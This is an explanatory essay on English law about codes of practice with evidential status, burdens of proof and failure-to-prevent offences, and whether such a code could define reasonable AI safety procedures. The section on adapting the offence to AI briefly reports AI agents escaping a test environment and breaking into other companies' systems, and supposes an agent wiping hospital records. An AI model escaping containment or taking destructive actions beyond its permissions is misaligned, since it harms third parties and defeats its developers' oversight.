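# Codes of practice with special evidential status as a way to define adequate AI safety procedures

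## What does it mean for a code of practice to have special evidential status?

A code of practice sets out how people should do something, such as drive safely or keep a building's water system free of dangerous bacteria. Many codes are only advice, and ignoring them is not in itself against the law. A code has special evidential status, and so carries more weight in court, when an Act specifies how judges and juries should treat the fact that someone followed or departed from it.

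The arrangement is relevant to AI because there is no settled account of what safety procedures are adequate for the most capable systems. Suppose a legislature made it a crime for an AI developer to fail to prevent certain serious harms, but gave a defence to any developer that could prove it had reasonable procedures in place. The court would need a standard for judging whether the procedures were reasonable. An obvious candidate is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025 under the EU AI Act. Explaining whether that document, or one like it, could serve as the standard requires some terms from the law of evidence. The terms below come from English law, as do many of the worked examples.

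### Statutes, regulations, approved codes and guidance

British workplace safety law uses all four kinds of document. The highest is a statute, also called an Act or primary legislation, which Parliament debates and passes. The statute here is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which puts broad duties on employers and others. Section 15 of the Act lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, make regulations. These are a form of delegated legislation, which is law that someone other than Parliament makes under a power Parliament has granted. Regulations bind people just as an Act does, and those made under section 15 can specify who commits an offence by breaking them and what defences are available.

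Under section 16, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, may approve a code to give practical guidance on the duties in the Act and the regulations. HSE must first consult other public bodies and get the minister's consent. It can approve all or part of a code written by an outside body, and it can later revise an approved code or withdraw approval. Breaking an approved code is not in itself an offence.

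HSE also publishes ordinary guidance, which ranks below the codes, as leaflets, books and web pages. HSE's *Legal reference* lists L8, on the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, as an approved code together with guidance, and L23, on lifting and carrying loads, as guidance alone. The two can read much alike to a safety manager, and HSE (2024) presents both kinds of document as advice, leaving readers free to comply with the law by other means. In a prosecution, a defendant who ignored L23 has no special case to answer, but one who ignored a relevant part of the L8 code must, under section 17 of the Act, show that they met the legal duty in another way, or the court will find against them on that point.

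A document's legal status depends on whether a provision in an Act attaches a consequence to it, and the document's title is a poor guide to this. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for the civil servants who prepare bills, warns that statutes use "code of practice" for different kinds of document, and that documents under other names can be essentially the same thing. On the Cabinet Office's reading, an Act that only requires a regulator to encourage trade bodies to write codes attaches no consequence to those codes.

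### Why a legislature leaves detail to a code

*Delegated Powers to Make Legislation*, a chapter on lawmaking in Commonwealth countries, gives the usual reasons parliaments let others write the detail: they are short of time, detailed law is hard to write, and some subjects are too technical for parliamentary debate. Those reasons apply equally to regulations and codes, but a code allows more latitude. According to the Cabinet Office, a code gives guidelines that people may depart from in appropriate circumstances, can include explanation and argument, and can encourage practice above the minimum the legislation sets. That suits fields where there are several sound ways to reach the same result, or where good practice changes faster than Parliament can legislate.

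The House of Lords Constitution Committee nevertheless insists, in *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025), that policy belongs in Acts and that ministers should avoid using guidance as "disguised legislation", because Parliament gets too little chance to examine it. But the committee accepts, in *The Legislative Process*, that delegating minor and technical matters is a necessary part of lawmaking. *House of Lords Constitution Committee Reports on Delegated Powers* (Elliott and Tierney, 2018) gives an example of the problem. A bill defined "hostile activity" only vaguely, and ministers offered reassurance that guidance would explain how they would use the power, but the draft code appeared only after the bill had left the Commons. The committee responded that "Guidance is not legislation and should not be treated as such."

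The government's own drafting advice supports the same conclusion. Departments have had written advice on the legal effect of statutory codes since at least January 1988, when the Lord Advocate, a government law officer, placed a note on the subject in the libraries of both Houses (Hansard 1988). The current Cabinet Office rule is that codes should not define specific legal obligations or set out "exceptions or defences". The restriction on defences is awkward for the AI proposal, because a code that settled what counts as reasonable procedures would come close to defining a defence. But the rule is a drafting convention, so Parliament can depart from it by passing an Act in other terms, and the Cabinet Office asks only that departments justify doing so.

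### Who proves what, and how firmly

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution must normally prove that the defendant is guilty. Under the model direction in the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the handbook judges use when directing juries, jurors may convict only if the evidence has made them sure of guilt. Being "sure" means the same as the older phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", and neither requires total certainty. When one jury asked whether the standard was "100% certainty", the judge said it was not, and the Court of Appeal approved the answer. However, *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports a survey that points to a serious risk of jurors taking "sure" to mean "absolutely certain", and the Judicial College had left its model direction unchanged.

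Civil courts use a lower standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, which requires a party to show that a fact is more likely than not. Criminal courts apply it to the few points that a defendant has to prove.

The legal burden is the duty to prove a disputed fact. In a shoplifting trial, the prosecution bears this burden for every element of the offence, including dishonesty. If the jurors still wonder at the end whether the shopper forgot to pay, they must acquit.

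An evidential burden is much lighter than a legal burden. It requires a party only to raise enough evidence to put a point in issue, after which the other side must disprove it. For example, a man who admits punching someone in a pub and pleads self-defence bears an evidential burden. There must be some evidence that he was defending himself, and his barrister's suggestion is not enough. Once that evidence exists, the prosecution has to make the jury sure that he was not acting in self-defence. HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that the judge decides during the trial whether there is enough evidence to raise a point, while the jury or magistrates decide at the end whether a party has discharged a legal burden.

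A reverse burden requires the defendant in a criminal trial to prove a particular point. For example, suppose police stop a chef walking home with a kitchen knife in her bag. If she is tried, the prosecution must prove that she had the knife in public, but she must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that she had a good reason.

Under a presumption, a court treats a fact as proved without sufficient evidence of it. For example, if someone posts a correctly addressed letter and it is not returned, the court accepts that it arrived unless the other side produces enough evidence that it did not. A presumption can help the prosecution by leaving the defence to disprove the fact. Codes whose breach counts as proof work similarly.

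Some defendants would be convicted under a reverse burden but acquitted under an evidential burden. Let *p* be the probability jurors assign to the chef's explanation being true. Under a reverse burden, they can acquit her only if *p* is above one half. Under an evidential burden, they can convict her only if they are sure the explanation is false, which means *p* is close to zero. The verdict therefore depends on the type of burden when *p* is at most one half but not close to zero. English courts put no number on "sure", so the lower limit of this range is vague.

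In *R v Lambert* (2001), Lord Steyn wrote that putting a legal burden on the accused interferes with the presumption of innocence much more than an evidential burden does. A court can reduce a legal burden to an evidential one to protect the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal did so in 2007 with a burden the Official Secrets Act 1989 placed on defendants, although in 2002 it had upheld a legal burden on defendants in health and safety law. So a legislature that writes "the defendant must prove" into an offence cannot be certain which burden the courts will enforce.

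### The range of effects a code can have

Without help from a statute, a code is somewhat difficult to admit as evidence at trial. The Cabinet Office explains that a code states its makers' opinion about what people ought to do, and that those makers are not witnesses and might not all qualify as experts. Courts do not normally treat such opinions as relevant to what the law requires. Documents without special status can still be admitted in other ways. For example, HSE advises its prosecutors to put industry guidance or expert evidence before the court when they expect a defendant to argue that a risk was unforeseeable. A statute can remove the difficulty by making the code admissible or by requiring the court to take it into account, and it can go much further.

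| Effect | What it means at trial | A code with this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | Either side may try to use the code, and the court gives it whatever weight seems right | HSE's manual handling guidance (L23) |
| Evidence the court must consider | The court has to take the code into account but may decide either way | Joint Money Laundering Steering Group guidance |
| Evidence that tends to prove or disprove liability | A party may rely on the code as pointing towards or away from liability | The Highway Code |
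| Breach as proof, unless the defendant shows an equivalent | The court takes the point as proved unless the defendant met the legal duty in another way (an equivalence route) | HSE's legionella code (L8) |
| Compliance as obedience to the law | The court treats a person who followed the code as having met the legal duty (a safe harbour) | Ofcom's illegal content codes |
| Binding rule | Breaking the code is itself a breach of the law | The City Code on Takeovers and Mergers |

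The differences in legal force between the rows are uneven. The Cabinet Office sees little practical difference between requiring a court to consider a code and letting parties rely on it as tending to prove liability, because in both cases the code is only one element in the decision and does not shift a burden of proof. The legionella code goes much further, since a breach leaves the defendant with a burden of proof. The Cabinet Office thinks that shifting a legal burden would normally give a code too much force, and it advises departments against treating the health and safety rule as a precedent. It would not call a binding rule a code of practice at all, since the content of a legal obligation belongs in legislation.

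The table omits codes that are used outside the courtroom and do not bear directly on whether a defendant is guilty. For example, an Act may require a public authority to "have regard" to a code, which means officials must give it due weight but can depart from it for good reason. Or a regulator may treat breach of a code as a ground for disciplinary action.

The greater a code's legal effect, the more its drafting matters. A jury cannot decide whether someone broke a provision that only urges people to be careful, so the Cabinet Office wants codes with legal effect to separate their prescriptive passages from explanation and encouragement. A party that relies on a code may also have to prove which text was in force at the relevant time, and that could be difficult if the code's makers revise it often.

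A legislature can decide separately what happens to a person who breaks the code and what happens to a person who follows it, although the table may suggest a single decision. An Act can deal with only one of these. Section 17 of the 1974 Act, for instance, attaches a consequence only to failure to observe a code. HSE assures employers that following an approved code is enough on the matters it covers, but section 17 contains no equivalent assurance. An Act could equally protect everyone who follows a code without changing the legal position of those who depart from it.

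A rule about breach of the code mostly helps the prosecution, because it reduces what the prosecution has to prove. Such a rule adds much less where the defendant already bears the legal burden, as a developer would if it had to prove that its procedures were reasonable, since a developer that proves nothing loses anyway. A rule about compliance helps the defendant, and it could make far more difference to that trial, because it would determine whether a developer that had fully followed the code had thereby proved its defence or had only produced one piece of evidence for it.

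## What would a court have to decide under a failure-to-prevent AI harm offence?

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone working for it does a specified wrong and the company cannot prove that it had proper procedures to prevent it. The United Kingdom has such offences for bribery, fraud and helping people evade tax. A proposal from August 2026 would adapt them to AI, so the existing offences are a good guide to what a court would have to decide.

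Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a company can be liable however junior the wrongdoer was, even if no director knew. Horder (2025) explains in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* that English courts used to treat a crime such as fraud as the company's own only if a director had committed it. Parliament has since extended this to economic crimes by senior managers, but a fraud by anyone more junior still does not make the company itself guilty of fraud.

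### Who proves what under the existing offences

The existing failure-to-prevent offences are in the Bribery Act 2010, the Criminal Finances Act 2017 and the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The fraud offence in the 2023 Act came into force on 1 September 2025.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | What the company must prove to escape conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery (2010 Act, section 7) | An associated person bribed someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company | It had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery |
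| Facilitating tax evasion (2017 Act, sections 45 and 46) | An associated person, acting as such, criminally helped someone to evade UK tax (section 45) or foreign tax (section 46) | It had the procedures that it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect, or it was not reasonable to expect any |
| Fraud (2023 Act, section 199) | An associated person of a large organisation committed a listed fraud offence, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients | The same as for tax evasion |

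An associated person is, roughly, anyone who performs services for the company, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. Suppose a sales agent bribes a hospital manager to buy a company's scanners. The prosecution must make the jury sure that the agent was working for the company, that the payment was a bribe and that the agent meant to win business for the company. The agent need not have been prosecuted first. If the prosecution proves all this, the jury must convict unless the company proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were adequate.

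The tax offences do not require an intention to benefit the company. Section 46, on foreign tax, instead requires a connection with the UK and conduct that would be criminal in both the UK and the foreign country. The fraud offence covers only organisations that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Horder objects to this limit because a small firm can commit a massive fraud, and he thinks conduct bad enough to be a crime should be a crime whoever commits it.

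Horder supports the defence. Sound procedures are evidence that managers have made a type of crime unacceptable to most of their staff, or at least harder to commit undetected. A company that can rely on them in court has a reason to invest in prevention, and less reason to hide offences or put all the blame on one employee.

### Official guidance without evidential status

All three Acts require a minister to publish guidance on the procedures companies can put in place. Each set of guidance uses the same six principles: procedures in proportion to the risk, commitment from the top of the company, risk assessment, due diligence, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. The three sets are the *Bribery Act 2010 guidance*, the UK government's *Tackling tax evasion* (2017) and, for fraud, the Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), which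 shares its title with the Act it explains.

None of the three Acts sets out how a court should treat this guidance. Section 9 of the Bribery Act covers publishing the guidance, revising it and consulting the governments in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and section 204 of the 2023 Act does much the same. The omission looks deliberate, because Parliament did include a presumption on another point in section 8 of the Bribery Act, where a court must presume that an employee performs services for the company unless someone shows otherwise.

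The Criminal Finances Act 2017 comes closest to the health and safety model. Its guidance takes effect only through regulations, which either House of Parliament can annul, and the Chancellor may approve guidance written by another body, much as HSE can. But the health and safety Act also attaches a consequence to breaking an approved code, while the Criminal Finances Act attaches none to departing from its guidance. A bank that fully followed Chancellor-approved guidance would still have to persuade the jury that its procedures were reasonable.

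The departments describe their guidance in the same way. The Ministry of Justice tells companies that only the courts can decide whether procedures were adequate, and that departing from its suggestions does not in itself raise a presumption against them. The Home Office adds that even strict compliance with its fraud guidance is not a safe harbour, because a company may face unusual risks that it has not addressed. Industry bodies may write guidance for their own sectors, but the Home Office says the Act does not let them issue it with statutory force.

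The Home Office also states that a court will take adherence to its principles into account. A court may well do so, but the Act does not require it. The guidance is therefore ordinary evidence, like HSE's leaflet on lifting and carrying.

### *Skansen* and the meaning of "adequate"

A jury first considered a contested "adequate procedures" defence in February 2018, in *R v Skansen Interiors*. The fullest account is *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by the company's own defence lawyers, Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson. Skansen was an office refurbishment firm in London with about 30 staff. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6 million in total and paid £10,000 in bribes to a project manager at the company that ran the tender. A new chief executive later became suspicious about a further payment of £29,000, began an internal investigation and found that the firm had no anti-bribery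 policy. The firm adopted one, stopped the payment, dismissed the managing director who had arranged it and went to the police. Prosecutors then charged the firm.

Skansen argued that a small business in a single open-plan office did not need elaborate controls. Its existing policies told staff to deal honestly with outsiders, several people had to approve each invoice, and the contracts prohibited bribery. Its lawyers also cited the £29,000 that the firm never paid as a sign that its procedures worked. The prosecution replied that Skansen had few records of efforts to prevent bribery, had never checked that staff had read the policies, had put nobody in charge of compliance and had changed nothing when the Bribery Act came in.

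The jury rejected the defence, as Clifford Chance reports in *First contested prosecution for failure to prevent bribery* (2018). By then Skansen was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

The verdict is a weak guide for other companies. Juries do not give reasons, so the case produced no judgment on what counts as adequate, as Ashurst notes in *Section 7 failure to prevent bribery offence*. Qureshi and colleagues infer that even small firms may need written procedures aimed specifically at bribery. That fits the evidence, but only the jurors know which gap was decisive. Skansen also lost even though its argument about its size matched the principle of proportionality in the official guidance.

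The word "adequate" caused some concern because a company needs this defence only after a bribe has got past its procedures, so a jury might reason that the procedures cannot have been adequate. A House of Lords committee considered the problem when it reviewed the Act in 2019, and its overall view of the Act was favourable (UK Parliament, *Bribery Act 2010 "an exemplary piece of legislation", say Lords Committee*, 2019). The committee believed that "adequate" was not meant to be stricter than "reasonable in all the circumstances" and wanted the guidance to make this clear, though it saw no need to amend the Act. It preferred the word "reasonable" for any future offence, and Parliament used that word in the fraud offence four years later.

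In the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019), the government agreed that the two wordings amounted to the same thing and noted that nobody had reported problems in practice. It rejected the committee's request for guidance suggesting procedures that would be likely to give smaller businesses a good defence. It said that businesses vary too much, that it would not be right for the government or prosecutors to suggest such procedures, and that companies should ask lawyers, compliance professionals or trade bodies instead. The government thus declined to write even an informal version of what a code with evidential status would provide.

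Case law has done little to fill the gap. The tax offences had been in force for about eight years before prosecutors brought the first charge, against an accountancy firm in Stockport, and Mondaq's *From paper tiger to a real bite* gives a provisional trial date of September 2027. Companies can also avoid trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to go ahead with the case if the company meets terms approved by a judge, such as a financial penalty.

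### Adapting the offence to AI

The existing offences would not cover harm that an AI system caused without human wrongdoing, because each requires a person to have committed a crime. WilmerHale, in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), gives the example of a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement about a profitable contract, knowing that the contract has not been signed. The company could be liable for failing to prevent fraud because the director may have been dishonest. If everyone involved had honestly believed the AI's draft, there would have been no fraud for the company to prevent.

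Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes an offence that does not require a human wrongdoer. He is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia's public sector. He made the proposal after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into other companies' systems.

Under his proposal, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

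- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system's knowledge or intentions would be irrelevant.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a system inside the company would count as deployment, as would releasing it to the public.

The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

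Suppose an AI agent escapes a developer's test environment and wipes a hospital's appointment records. The prosecution would have to prove the damage and the link to the developer's system, but not that wiping the records was a crime or that anyone at the company wanted it to happen.

Slabe's offence moves almost the whole question of blame into the defence. In a fraud case, the prosecution has to prove a dishonest act before the company's procedures matter. Under Slabe's offence, an accident could be enough to convict unless the developer proved it had taken reasonable precautions. He calls the proposal in substance a "negligence offense with the onus of persuasion reversed". The legal meaning of "reasonable precautions" would therefore matter even more than the meaning of "adequate procedures" does in a bribery trial.

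The proposal is only an outline and would need careful drafting. Slabe describes the defence in one place as reasonable precautions, but in another he has the company proving "all reasonable care", which a court could take to mean every sensible step available. He also alternates between harm the system caused and harm to which it materially contributed. The second version would cover many more cases, including some where a human criminal used the system but contributed most to the harm.

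### Why not another form of liability?

Civil claims are one alternative to a criminal offence, and Slabe thinks they have a part to play. But a victim may have commercial reasons not to sue, and damages only transfer money between two parties. A criminal conviction publicly condemns the conduct, and a court could order the company to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe also argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it holds the evidence. Criminalising inadequate procedures has some precedent in the United States, where wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme is a federal crime.

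Another possibility is to treat the AI like an employee. American law generally makes a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. As Slabe describes it, Mihailis Diamantis's version would count an AI's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. An AI also has no state of mind, so a court would have to infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, and such a pattern may be hard to prove. Prosecutors would still need to show that the AI's behaviour met the definition of an existing crime.

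Strict liability would go further by making developers liable however careful they had been. Gabriel Weil has argued for this in civil law, comparing frontier AI development to keeping wild animals. Slabe is sympathetic to this when the aim is compensation, but he rejects it for a serious crime. Convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and could deter careful developers from useful work.

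However, under both of these alternatives a court could decide liability without ruling on what good AI safety procedures are, an advantage that Slabe does not discuss. The failure-to-prevent model lets careful developers avoid liability, but the jury has to judge how much care is enough.

Slabe maintains that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". That depends on whether the developer can predict what a jury will accept. If it cannot, it has a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Qureshi and colleagues raised this concern after *Skansen*, where the authorities had learned of the bribes only because the firm reported itself. The risk is at least as great for AI because, as Slabe himself complains, the public depends largely on voluntary disclosure.

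### The chatbot offence that the House of Lords backed

Parliament has already considered a narrower AI offence. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026. They would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, the prohibited content would also include pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Companies would have to assess the risks and deal with those they could identify before making a chatbot available in the UK. Offenders could face fines and up to five years in prison.

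The government preferred to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's law on harmful online content. In June 2026 RPC still described the amendments as at an early stage and expected the government to resist them in the House of Commons. By that account, they had the support of one House but were not yet law.

This offence concerns what a chatbot produces, whereas Slabe's concerns the damage a system does. But the duty to deal with identifiable risks leads to a similar problem, because a court would have to decide which risks a developer should have identified and how much it should have done about them.

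### What a jury would have to go on

A jury trying an AI developer would have no official guidance to consult, unlike a jury in a bribery or fraud trial, which can look at such guidance even though no statute gives it special weight. That guidance's six principles would apply in general terms, since any developer can assess its risks, train its staff and review its controls. But they do not specify how secure a test environment should be, how closely a developer should monitor its agents, or which test results should delay a release.

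The jury would probably hear expert witnesses who disagreed on these points, and see the developer's own safety policies. The judge could tell the jurors who had to prove what, and to what standard. But they would have no text with any standing in a criminal trial that defined reasonable AI safety procedures.

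## How does a health and safety code shift the burden of proof?

Unlike a jury in an AI case, which would have too little official text to go on, British employers in 1970 had too much. Five government departments and seven inspectorates administered nine groups of workplace safety statutes. The government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the system. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), led to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which breaking an approved code can count as proof in a criminal trial.

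### Why the Robens committee wanted codes

The old law was long but not very effective. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules supported the statutes. Yet about 1,000 people died at work each year, and in roughly five out of six accidents that factories reported, nobody had broken a specific rule. A new regulation took five years on average to go from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen.

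The committee thought that regulations laying down exact methods soon go out of date, but that vague ones leave people unsure what to do. It proposed that an Act state broad duties, regulations mostly set objectives, and easily revised codes describe the methods. One of its models was air pollution law, which required certain factories to use the "best practicable means" of preventing offensive emissions. The chief inspector published standards after discussing them with the industry, and a factory that met them was presumed to meet the legal requirement.

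Accidents at power presses fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971 after regulations came in, and the committee accepted this as strong evidence that regulations could work. But it recommended always considering whether a code would do before making a new regulation.

Some of the people the Robens committee consulted feared that codes would be hard to enforce in exactly the cases that needed strict enforcement. The committee answered that inspectors should be able to take approved codes into account when ordering an employer to make improvements, and that the codes should be admissible in evidence before tribunals. It also wanted prosecutors to reserve criminal charges for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. Section 17 of the Act goes well beyond these proposals, which did not include treating a breach of a code as proof of a crime.

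The Act does contain the broad duties the committee wanted. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 similarly requires employers to protect other people whom their work may affect, such as customers and passers-by. Ashton describes the qualifying phrase as a concession needed to get such general duties into the Act. Most later arguments about who has to prove what centred on that phrase.

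### How a code gains approval

Section 16 lets HSE approve codes written by others, so a trade association could draft one, but only HSE could give it evidential status. A code can cover only existing duties under sections 2 to 7 of the Act, health and safety regulations or certain older laws.

HSE largely chooses whom to consult before it seeks the Secretary of State's consent, although the Secretary of State can tell it to consult others. Section 16 does not guarantee employers or trade unions a say, and it does not require ministers to lay the code before Parliament. Parliament has more control over guidance under the Criminal Finances Act 2017, although that guidance has far less effect in court. The Robens committee had accepted some loss of parliamentary control as inevitable because Parliament lacked time to debate the technical detail.

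After approving a code, HSE must issue a written notice that identifies the code, gives the date approval takes effect and lists the legal provisions the code covers. To revise the code or withdraw its approval, HSE must consult, obtain consent and issue a notice again.

These notices matter at trial because section 17 applies only if an approved code covered the relevant duty at the time of the alleged offence. A prosecutor cannot hold an employer to a revision that took effect after an accident. The code's status is easy to prove, since the court will accept a document that appears to be an HSE notice as genuine unless someone proves otherwise.

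### Section 17 step by step

Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, breaking an approved code is not in itself an offence or a ground for civil liability. The special rule described below applies only in criminal proceedings, so an injured worker suing for damages cannot rely on it.

HSE's legionella code, L8, shows how the rule works. Legionella bacteria multiply in warm water and can cause a fatal form of pneumonia in people who breathe in contaminated droplets. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002 require an employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk before carrying out work that could expose staff to a hazardous substance, including bacteria. L8 covers this duty, among others, and gives guidance on what the assessment should include.

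Suppose a factory has a cooling tower that gives off a fine spray, but its assessment deals only with taps and showers. HSE prosecutes the company for failing to make a suitable and sufficient assessment. Section 17 would affect the trial as follows:

1. The judge decides whether L8's passages on assessment are relevant to the duty. If they are, the prosecution can put them in evidence.
2. The prosecution makes the jury sure that the company did not follow those passages at the relevant time, because its assessment left out the tower.
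3. The jury must then treat it as proved that the assessment was not suitable and sufficient, unless the company shows otherwise. The prosecution does not need an expert to explain why the tower should have been included.
4. The company can still use the equivalence route by proving that it met the duty in another way. It might show that a water treatment contractor had studied the tower separately and that managers had acted on the findings.

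The Act does not specify the standard of proof for the company's alternative. HSE reads section 17 as requiring the accused to show that it took suitable alternative measures, and the normal standard for a defendant with a legal burden is the balance of probabilities. If the jurors think the contractor's study was as likely to be inadequate as adequate, the company fails on that point, whereas without the code the same doubt would have led to an acquittal.

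Section 17 applies only to the matter to which the code is relevant, so the prosecution must still prove everything else, including that the company employed the people at risk. Evidence that most of its competitors ignore L8 would not help the company, because it has to show that it met the legal duty.

The rule also applies only to text that HSE has approved. In 2013 HSE moved most of the technical detail on legionella, including the temperatures at which to store and distribute hot water, out of L8 and into ordinary guidance. Failing to meet one of those temperatures may be evidence of poor control, but it does not in itself trigger section 17. HSE can thus choose how much of its advice can give rise to a presumption, and it can keep fast-changing figures outside the code.

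### Section 40 and the cases on what the prosecution must prove

Section 40 contains a second reverse burden, which does not depend on any code. Where a duty applies only so far as is reasonably practicable, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. HSE describes the test as weighing the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer can refuse a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Employees have a duty under section 7 to take reasonable care, and the prosecution must prove that they failed to do so.

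In *R v HTM* (2006), the Court of Appeal considered what an employer may rely on to meet the section 40 burden. Two men working for a traffic management firm died in January 2002 while moving a mobile lighting tower on a motorway site. According to the law firm CMS's *R v HTM: reasonable practicability examined*, both were experienced and under no time pressure, and the accepted practice was to lower the lights first. The prosecution wanted to stop the company arguing that the accident was unforeseeable or that the men had caused it themselves.

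The court allowed both arguments. LCCSA's *R v HTM LTD* (2006), a case note from a London solicitors' association, reports that a defendant may bring evidence that it took all reasonable steps to eliminate the likelihood of the risk. A jury later acquitted the company unanimously, so an employer can win under section 40. But HTM had to raise foreseeability as part of its own case, and later decisions left much of that issue for defendants to address.

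In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords settled how much the prosecution must prove before the burden shifts. A worker died in 2003 when his dumper truck tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that there were no witnesses and that investigators never established the precise cause. The trial court fined his employer £75,000, the contractor on the site £100,000 and a director of both companies £75,000, according to SHP, a health and safety magazine.

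The Lords rejected the companies' argument that the prosecution should have to identify and prove what they had done wrong. Sections 2 and 3 require employers to achieve a result, that people are not exposed to risk, and the prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve it. Lord Hope thought that where someone has been injured at work, the facts will usually be enough to prove this. The employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

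This has limits, because the law is concerned with real risks, not trivial or fanciful ones. Lord Hope cited a case in which a headmaster was convicted after a pupil fell on a playground step. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the child to a real risk. If nobody has been hurt, the prosecution has to identify the particular risk and bring evidence of it.

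In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied *Chargot* to a case in which the prosecution had relied on codes and standards. A nine-year-old boy reached through a 160 mm gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The gate opened and crushed him. The prosecution alleged that the firm that installed the gate's electrical components had breached regulations, standards and codes of practice. The defence could point to evidence that it was common to put the button there and that no standard prohibited it. The trial judge stopped the case on this charge, partly because he thought the prosecution had not shown that the risk was foreseeable.

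The Court of Appeal reversed the decision without considering the codes. A child could reach the button from outside and had died doing so, and that was enough for the case to continue. The court suggested that the prosecution's complicated presentation of its case might have distracted the judge.

That decision went slightly too far on foreseeability. Local Government Lawyer recounts that the Supreme Court decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a civil case on workplace noise, while two later criminal appeals, *Tangerine* and *Veolia* (2011), were pending. The Court of Appeal took that ruling into account in both appeals, which Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* discusses, and accepted that whether anyone could foresee some danger is relevant to whether there was a real risk. The prosecution still does not have to prove that the accident itself was foreseeable.

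### What section 17 adds

Under section 17, a court can take as proved only matters that the prosecution has to prove. *Chargot* leaves few such matters when an employer is on trial under section 2 or 3 after an accident. Reasonable practicability is not one of them, because section 40 already makes the employer prove it. The code is admissible on that question, but only as evidence.

Section 17 can help the prosecution more when nobody has been hurt. If an inspector finds a neglected cooling tower before anyone falls ill, there is no injury to use as evidence of risk. But if the company has departed from a part of L8 that is relevant to whether people were at risk, the court takes the risk as proved unless the company shows that it controlled the danger in another way.

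The section has its greatest effect on specific duties that are not limited to what is reasonably practicable, such as the duty to make a suitable and sufficient assessment. Section 40 does not apply to that duty, so without the code the prosecution would have to prove every weakness in the assessment. Lord Hope drew a related distinction in *Chargot*. Sections 4 to 6 of the Act require more particular measures than sections 2 and 3, and a prosecutor who alleges a breach of sections 4 to 6 must identify what the defendant failed to do.

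Even where the employer bears the burden of proof, prosecutors have reason to use a code early. HSE advises them to show during their own case which measures would have been reasonably practicable, since they may not get another chance after that case closes. Lawyers call this "advance rebuttal". Codes can also affect the sentence, because a court may consider how far the defendant fell short of the appropriate standard.

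### What an employer gains by following a code

An employer that follows an approved code avoids the presumption in section 17, because the prosecution has no departure to prove, and it can rely on the code as evidence that it did what was reasonably practicable. The Act does not give the employer immunity, however, and HSE's assurance that following a code is normally enough to comply on the matters the code covers is only the regulator's view of the law.

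The assurance still has practical value because HSE decides whether to prosecute in many cases. But it does not bind a court, and HSE is not the only prosecutor. The Crown Prosecution Service brought charges under the 1974 Act in a 2021 case about a death in a nursing home.

A jury would probably need a good reason to find that an employer should have done more than the official code recommended. Such a reason might be that managers knew of a danger the code did not address, or that the code had fallen behind industry knowledge. Relying on the absence of a rule is risky, since in *EGS* the lack of any standard against the position of the button did not prevent a trial.

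Section 17 creates a presumption against employers that do not follow the code. Unlike the air pollution standards that the Robens committee admired, it creates no presumption in favour of those that do. An employer therefore has a strong reason to follow the code, or to keep records that would prove its alternative was as good, but it cannot be certain that compliance will be a complete defence.

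### Is the reverse burden fair?

Sections 17 and 40 can each lead to a conviction even when the jury is not sure that the defendant broke the law. The objection is that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence, which Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

The European Court of Human Rights set out the basic test in *Salabiaku v France* (1988). A man had collected a trunk at a Paris airport, and customs officers found 10 kg of cannabis in it. French customs law presumed that a person in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them. The court found no violation. It reasoned that every legal system uses presumptions, but that states must keep them within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

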